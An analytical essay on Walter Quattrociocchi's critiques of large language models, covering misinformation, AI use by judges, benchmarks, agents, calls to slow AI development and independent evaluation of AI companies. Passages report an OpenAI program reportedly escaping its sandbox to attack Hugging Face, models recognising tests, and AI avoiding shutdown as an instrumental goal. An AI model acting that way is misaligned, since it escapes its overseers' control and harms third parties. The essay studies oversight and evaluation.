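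The second group sounded more partisan than the people they were imitating. When DeepSeek was told only that the users it was imitating were politically neutral, 71 percent of its replies were neutral. When the prompt included the users' earlier posts, the share fell to 13 percent. Real users put an emoji in about 13 percent of their posts and a hashtag in about 4 percent, while over 49 percent of Mistral's replies contained them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. When given a user's posts, Google's models also wrote toxic replies more often than the real users, whose rate was about 5 percent.

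Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration" and attribute it to training that gives extra weight to slogans and labels, but they did not test that explanation. The prompts contained only political posts, and the team acknowledges that including a user's other posts might have produced a milder imitation. The larger Gemini model also reproduced its users' politics fairly well. The result is a good reason not to use such agents in place of voters in a poll or a simulated debate. It is not direct evidence about polarization, because the study did not show the replies to readers and measure their reactions. A campaign that ran thousands of such accounts might well make the other side look more extreme than it is, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

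### The case that the fears are overblown

Some researchers have argued since the first months of ChatGPT that generative AI would do little to worsen misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reasoned that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few, and a small, partisan and distrustful minority sought out most of them. Lower production costs would not give anyone more time to read. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would not see better-made falsehoods either.

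Two of the three returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the outsized effects predicted for that year did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt from the same work, they add that the hard part is getting political material seen at all, and that personalised messages have at most small effects. The *Science* experiments support them on personalisation but make their general view that persuasion is difficult look less secure, at least once someone has started a conversation.

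Quattrociocchi shares much of this argument. In his slides for a 2026 talk, *Epistemia and the limits of LLMs*, he writes that information "spreads through confirmation" and not like a virus, which is close to saying that demand drives it. He also told Science Media Centre Spain that misinformation was not the only danger.

They differ over the risk that a chatbot gives a plausible but false answer to someone who asked in good faith, which the 2023 article mostly set aside. According to the article, there was no clear way for such mistakes to spread and harm society, and publishers could be expected to control the errors that reached the news. But people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention, so the limit on attention protects them much less. The argument from trusted sources also changes if the chatbot becomes one of them. A fifth of US teenagers regularly get news from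 chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

### Why fluency is not judgment in court

In July 2026 Quattrociocchi applied his argument to the courts in *LLM e ragionamento giuridico. Perché la fluidità non è giudizio* (Quattrociocchi, 2026), an essay for the Italian law journal *Questione Giustizia*. He observes that generative AI reached legal work through ordinary consumer tools, not through any reform. He thinks legal writing is especially exposed to epistemia because a well-organised judgment that cites precedents looks legitimate at once, and a model can produce that appearance without establishing any facts. A human judge arrives at the polished text after a process of checking, whereas a model starts with plausible text and succeeds by producing it.

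His best argument is that a model cannot be held responsible for its decisions. A judge must give reasons, which the parties and higher courts can challenge, and is responsible for any errors. This argument would hold even for a model that was almost always right, so it does not depend on his disputed claim that models cannot recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Quattrociocchi would let judges use a model to reorganise or summarise long documents, to reword passages whose substance they have already established, and to explore case law that they will then verify. He objects to using one to suggest which rule applies, compare legal solutions or weigh competing interests. In his view, the tool's effect matters, not the judge's intention, because an unchecked suggestion can steer the reasoning even when the judge signs the final decision. He therefore asks for training in what he calls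 "non-delega", or not delegating, in which judges would learn to notice when a text is merely well built and to watch how they reach their own decisions. He does not expect any future model to remove the need for this.

Quattrociocchi's distinction is hard to apply. He says that a model may make material easier to reach but must not select what is relevant, yet a summary of a thousand-page file has to leave most of it out. A judge who reads only the summary has delegated part of the judgment through a use of AI that Quattrociocchi permits. He cites no study of judges in the essay, and no case in which a judge went wrong this way. Researchers could test his main fear by giving judges the same file with and without a model's draft and comparing their decisions.

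### The wrong years and the forgotten question

In a Facebook post that circulated in November 2025, Quattrociocchi described a demonstration for his students in which he gave a model epidemiological data for 2010 to 2014 and asked for a chart. The chart included values from 2020 and 2021. He explained that far more data exists for the pandemic years, so the model produced values from them instead of following the dataset.

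That may be what happened, but he does not name the model or give the prompt, and one chart can't establish the cause. A chatbot that writes and runs a plotting program would probably avoid this mistake, because the program would read its values from the file. Repeating the task with other years and datasets would show whether errors cluster where data are plentiful.

The post lists failures that other people had reported to Quattrociocchi. A model explaining a medical report read an abbreviation as an obstetric term, although the patient had male anatomy, and then explained the mismatch away as a typing error. A news monitor presented articles several months old as new. Managers received figures that were wrong by orders of magnitude, in prose confident enough to pass a first look. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, since people rarely report correct output. Quattrociocchi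 says the problem is not one of percentage accuracy, but the error rate matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to check.

In *The slop of generative AI*, the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli (2025) retells two more cases from Quattrociocchi's posts. A newspaper printed an article that still contained the chatbot's closing offer to adapt the text for another publication. A large consulting firm put invented citations into a government report and had to refund part of its fee. Quattrociocchi took these cases to mean that "we have delegated judgment to a statistical language engine". The newspaper case at least shows that publishers' controls, on which the 2023 article relied, sometimes fail. A careful proofreader would have caught the chatbot's offer, but someone had to look up the citations to find that they were invented.

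### Do young people delegate the most?

*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's October 2025 press release for the PNAS study that Quattrociocchi coordinated, describes a tendency to delegate judgment, "especially among younger generations". It gives no figures by age, and the experiments it describes compare people with models rather than age groups. The Pew figures show that many teenagers use chatbots for news, but not that they delegate judgment to them, since a teenager may check what the chatbot says.

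*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that relying on a chatbot can weaken a skill. The study followed 67 people for a month. In each session, they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percent while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. According to MIT News, about a quarter of them still felt they were improving.

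This fits Quattrociocchi's warning, but the study is small and its results are mixed. The accuracy of participants' first guesses before they talked to the chatbot did not change significantly over the month. Every participant used the chatbot, so the study cannot show how people would have done without it. Rani and colleagues also cite research in which users of generative AI reported less mental effort, and in which reliance grew with repeated use.

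None of these results compares younger people with older ones, so they don't prove the claim that young people delegate to AI the most. Delegating is evidently not confined to the young. MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it, and working professionals ran the newspaper and the consulting firm.

### What he recommends

His main advice to users is to verify AI output. He argues in the Facebook post that verification is always external to the model, so the user has to do it. He also observes that only people who already know a subject can recognise an invented detail. His advice is therefore hardest to follow for the people who need it most, who will have to check another source or ask someone who knows the subject. Nardelli concludes from this that people should learn a subject properly before they use AI to work on it.

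Bini and Quattrociocchi argue that a well-written essay no longer shows that a pupil understands its subject, so schools should assess how well pupils can question a text. The MIT study offers some support, because participants later did better at unaided detection when the chatbot had asked them questions than when it had supplied answers. But pupils can also ask a chatbot for critical questions about a text, so teachers would probably have to do some of this testing in person.

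Pre-bunking, which he proposed earlier, is also a form of media literacy. Rani and colleagues note that it has shown promise but often generalises poorly, because the teacher has to anticipate the specific tricks people will meet. A chatbot's fluent wrong answer may involve no trick, so the habit of checking sources would probably help more against such answers.

The advice to judges also applies to other professionals. They can let a model help with drafting, but they should decide the substance themselves and check any source it supplies before they sign. Under that advice, the consulting firm would have looked up every citation before sending its report to the government.

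## 2026: hype, fears of superintelligence and independent checks on AI companies

In May 2026 Quattrociocchi spoke at the conference of GARR, the network that connects Italy's universities and research institutes. Most of his earlier warnings concerned people who trust a chatbot's answers. At GARR he also disputed the claim that AI companies had already reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can.

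### What benchmark scores prove

Quattrociocchi accepts that machines can now pass for people in writing and that benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to score and compare models, are valuable engineering tools. But benchmarks simplify tasks, fix the goal in advance and reward expected answers. As more money depends on the scores, developers train their models towards the tests. He thinks this produces systems that do well under test conditions but "degrade under novelty, uncertainty, or distribution shifts". A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model handles in use. He credits recent progress to more data, larger models, faster chips and commercial incentives, which he says changed "feasibility" rather than "cognition".

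He argues that general intelligence would probably produce high scores, but high scores alone do not demonstrate general intelligence. He is right, though high scores are still evidence. Suppose a generally intelligent system would certainly pass some test, and a system without general ability would pass it with probability q. A pass then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 1/q. If a model could have memorised the questions, q might be 0.9 and the odds would barely change. With hard new questions, q might be 0.05 and the odds would rise twentyfold. His criticism is therefore strongest for old public benchmarks and weakest for problems that nobody had solved before.

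He also says that, outside the tests, AI reliably covers only a limited part of real jobs, productivity gains have been modest, and many deployments break when conditions change slightly. The slide does not name the studies behind these claims. Modest productivity gains are weak evidence about what a system can do, because firms often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

Quattrociocchi also bases an argument on lossless compression, the technique behind zip files, which shortens a text by exploiting its repetitions. His slides describe a comparison in which people and several LLMs completed the same prompts. The models' texts became more compressible as they got longer. He suggests that this may be a visible sign of how the models generate text. The result indicates that their wording is repetitive, but a repetitive text can still contain a new idea.

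### Are autonomous agents hype?

An agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a file system or an email account, so it can carry out a task in many steps. On one of his slides, Quattrociocchi asks whether "agentification" is hype or reality. He does not answer directly, but says investors are betting on it and the first step is to compare how people and LLMs form judgments.

A quicker way to find out is to give agents work and see whether they finish it. By late 2026 they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so in programming, at least, they are more than hype.

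His doubts carry more weight where work is hard to check, because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices a mistake, completes a 100-step task without error only 37 percent of the time. If a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent retries those steps, the figure rises to about 90 percent. Programmers can check an agent's work by running and testing the code, but someone negotiating a contract mostly has no such check. The external verification that Quattrociocchi recommends as protection against unreliable AI therefore also helps make agents useful.

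### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument became more political in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, called for caution. Modica's *Bisogna rallentare l'AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and that progress would still seem fast. According to il Giornale's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli Ai* (2026), Amodei feared that AI's growing ability to improve itself could outpace people's understanding of the process. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the appeal. Multiplayer.it's *'L'IA potrebbe ucciderci tutti'* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed it to keep the American lead.

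Italian newspapers and magazines were soon discussing whether AI could kill everyone. Il Post's *L'intelligenza artificiale potrebbe ucciderci tutti?* (2026) called this a distant possibility, but one that people would discuss more as AI became more powerful and autonomous.

Quattrociocchi gave his fullest reply on 14 September to the online magazine Formiche, in *L'affidabilità dell'AI richiede controlli indipendenti e regole comuni. Parla Quattrociocchi* (Santucci, 2026). He focused on Amodei's admission that companies cannot be left to certify their own systems, and on the proposal to give independent evaluators very deep access to the models. He called this "a step in the right direction". He had little interest in what he called prophecies about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, which he described as scenarios built on many assumptions that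 are hard to quantify.

A long chain of assumptions makes a scenario less likely. Five independent assumptions, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, would all hold about 3 percent of the time. But nobody would accept a 3 percent chance of a plane crashing, and several different chains of events might lead to the same disaster. If a risk is hard to quantify, that is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of it, including reassuring ones.

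### Danger as advertising

Lorenzo Santucci, the interviewer, asked whether the large technology companies were using safety to raise their own status. Quattrociocchi replied that incentives explain this without a conspiracy theory. He said a company gets better publicity by saying its product may become uncontrollable than by saying it has built an excellent statistical tool. In his view, claims about AI's power and its danger can reinforce each other.

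Carrer and Chiusi (2026), in *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, examined 563 articles that four national newspapers printed between May and August 2024. The papers usually presented the benefits of AI as real, with examples mostly from the companies selling it. They presented the risks as hypothetical, often as machines dominating people, and said almost nothing about the effects of systems already in use. Silicon Valley's account dominated the coverage, and critics from civil society were absent. The study suggests that the industry had a large influence on how readers understood both the promise and the danger of AI, but it does not test whether frightening stories help a company's sales, and the articles are two years older than the September dispute.

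Luca De Biase, an Italian technology journalist, made a similar complaint about an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI program reportedly left its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test software, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *L'uso dell'AI nella guerra alla realtà*, De Biase (2026) called the story another case of treating AI as a person, and found the account opaque and useful mainly to Big Tech.

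Publicity cannot explain all of the alarm. Vietti (2026) reports in *Noi, l'Ai e la fine del mondo* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of Amodei's appeal, believing that AI would soon escape human control. Someone who quits the company has little to gain from making its product sound powerful. A danger can also be real even if a company has a motive for describing it. Quattrociocchi himself told Santucci that the safety problems are real, and that this is why the companies should not be the ones to define the risk, measure it and certify the solution.

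The next day he put a different danger first. The headline of Il Fatto Quotidiano's *IA, il professore* (2026) quotes him as saying that the real apocalypse would be the bursting of the bubble. The newspaper's summary refers to trillions invested without revenue, but AI companies do have revenue from subscriptions and business customers, so the complaint makes more sense if it is about profits. A financial crash is a serious risk, but whether the technology is dangerous is a separate question, since a technology can keep spreading after a crash, as the internet did after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

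### What he wants companies to do

He bases his proposals to Formiche on his account of text generation as a random walk. He argues that an LLM has no general criterion for establishing whether its output is true. This is a more careful claim than the one in the December paper, that models have no metacognition at all, and he adds that a model can be "extraordinarily accurate". But asking a model to certify its own answer means consulting the same kind of generator again, so the check has to come from outside.

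From this he derives four rules. Imagine a company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices.

1. Whoever generates should not certify. The developer of the agent could test it, but somebody else would decide whether it was reliable enough.
2. Independent researchers should have access to the model. He wants this access to be stable, with common protocols, shared criteria and results that others can reproduce. Otherwise, he says, those under inspection also choose how the inspection works.
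3. Technical limits should apply to actions with real consequences. The agent might prepare any payment but be unable to send more than €500 without approval.
4. A named person should be responsible. If the agent paid a fraudulent invoice, the company could not blame the software.

The third rule does the most to limit harm when everything else fails, because it works even if the evaluators have missed a fault. But every approval takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve hundreds of correct payments may stop looking at them, like the clinician who signs without reading.

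Quattrociocchi compares the present arrangement to letting a drug maker decide whether its own medicine works, what its side effects are and whether it may go on sale. The comparison is useful, but it still leaves room for companies to test their own products. Drug companies run and pay for many of their own trials, while regulators set the standards, inspect the data and make the final decision. AI regulators could do the same.

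Testing a model is harder than testing a drug in some ways. A drug trial examines a treatment for a particular illness, but people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes. Companies also change their models every few months. Some models show signs of recognising a test, so they might behave differently afterwards.

He also warned that rules designed around the resources of the largest companies could shut out smaller ones and strengthen the incumbents. To prevent this, he says the protocols should be public, consistent and applied openly. This would make it harder to write rules secretly in one company's favour, but it wouldn't make evaluations cheaper, and fixed costs are hardest for small firms to afford. Lighter duties for less capable models would address that problem more directly.

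The EU's AI Act already provides some of the legal basis for independent checks. It allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so. Carrer and Chiusi noticed that Italian newspapers kept printing calls for unspecified "rules" on AI as though the Act did not exist. Quattrociocchi's rules are more specific, and the next step would be to identify which of them the Act leaves out.

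### Trump, China and the race

Quattrociocchi thinks Trump perfectly represents the logic of a race. If the only question is whether the United States or China gets there first, any caution looks like a lost advantage. He objects that speed does not produce reliability, which requires checks, operating limits, controlled access and outside responsibility.

That is true of reliability, but it does not address the worry behind the race, that a less scrupulous rival will gain power by going faster. Trump later softened his tone. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). That condition relies on the same race logic that Quattrociocchi had criticised.

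China had dismissed the calls to slow down as a way of holding back its development. Quattrociocchi told Santucci that China had some reason to react this way, because Amodei had asked in the same text for cooperation on safety and for tighter restrictions on selling chips and advanced technology to China. The two requests can be consistent, since rivals sometimes agree on limits while denying each other weapons, but they make it easy for Beijing to treat the offer of cooperation as a tactic. Public protocols and reproducible results might help, because each side could check the other's evaluations without trusting its motives.

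### The Riemann proof as a test

Two months after the interview, mathematics supplied an unusually clear test of his views. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note that begins: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". Maddmaths!'s *L'AI ha dimostrato l'Ipotesi di Riemann?* (2026) quotes the sentence. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function

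ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself does not settle on a value. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis places every zero of this function on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of the zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results, regardless of whether a person or an LLM wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. People still have to confirm that the final formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, verified the code, as Maddmaths!'s *Ipotesi di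 Riemann* (2026) describes.

This is almost exactly what Quattrociocchi had asked for. Anthropic's model helped produce the proof, and outsiders who did not need Anthropic's permission checked it with a tool that is not a language model. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But it does not fit the demand for constant human verification in Il Fatto Quotidiano's summary of his views, because nobody could have read 17 million lines. The result was trustworthy because the check was external and mechanical, and people looked only at the small part a machine cannot check.

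It fits his doubts about novelty much less well. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the model cannot have recalled one. In the terms used above, q is tiny. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was therefore a joint achievement, but the model's share was still new mathematics.

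Natalini (2026) reports in *Ipotesi di Riemann* that a shorter version of the proof appeared within a week, with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. The first version evidently contained much that the argument didn't need, but it was still correct and original.

Quattrociocchi could answer that mathematics is a special case because its rules never change and Lean rejects a bad step at once, so a model can try again as many times as needed. A doctor with an unusual patient gets no such signal. This is a good reply, but he would have to give up the general claim that these systems degrade under novelty. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that they are less dependable on new problems where nothing can check them. He could also point out that verifying a proof is not the same as understanding it. Maddmaths! reported that mathematicians were still reconstructing the argument in ordinary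 language.

### Can an evaluator publish bad news?

No kernel can certify that an AI model is safe, so people have to do much of the checking, and the company controls what they see. Quattrociocchi told Santucci that it is easy to say "we want to be verified". His test of real openness is whether a verifier can reach conclusions the company dislikes, publish them and keep its access.

Anthropic announced its terms a month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

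In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that progress at the company had sped up. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company is unlikely to want such criticism of its own risk report, so the arrangement passes the first two parts of Quattrociocchi's test. It will take years to see whether METR keeps its access, and the agreement was less than two months old in early December.

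The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers speed up. That reason may well be sound, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. But outside readers then have to trust METR's conclusion, whereas they can rerun the Riemann proof themselves. METR's conclusion therefore falls short of the reproducible results Quattrociocchi wants. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without making that evidence public.

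OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters if the model in the report goes on sale in the meantime. OpenAI's decision to take on METR after METR criticized Anthropic is a modest good sign, because it means METR could publish bad news about one company without losing access to another.

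Both companies do better on publication than on common protocols. Each negotiated its own terms with evaluators it had accepted, so each company still has a say in its own inspection. Quattrociocchi's objection to relying on a company's concession therefore applies to both agreements, although they give outsiders much more than a press release would.

### Does a dangerous system have to understand?

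People who take extreme risks seriously can accept much of what Quattrociocchi says about understanding and still reject his conclusion about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term by how well a system performs, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from competence, whether or not the machine is conscious. A system that effectively pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm without understanding what the goal means to anyone. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve many goals, so it could do both without any wish to survive.

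Much simpler software has already done damage without understanding anything. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy, so he had it install itself one time in seven even on machines that reported one. That was far too often, and the copies overwhelmed thousands of computers. Proof that the worm had no beliefs about the world would not have helped the administrators.

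The same applies to the Hugging Face incident. De Biase may be right that people described the program too much like an escaping prisoner. But if it did leave its test environment and attack another company's systems, the security problem is the same however people describe it.

"Performance is not cognition" offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because the feared harm depends on performance. Quattrociocchi's practical rules, which include limits on an agent's actions and independent tests, make sense whether the agent understands its instructions or only continues text. Many people who fear superintelligence ask for similar measures, though Amodei also wants capabilities to grow more slowly.

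His doubts about novelty are relevant to the extreme scenarios, because a system that fails whenever conditions change would be bad at carrying out a long plan against people who notice it and respond. The Riemann proof weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, since a mathematical problem, unlike a security team, stays the same while someone works on it. Better evidence would come from tests in which agents pursue a long task while defenders change the conditions, with evaluators free to publish how far the agents got.
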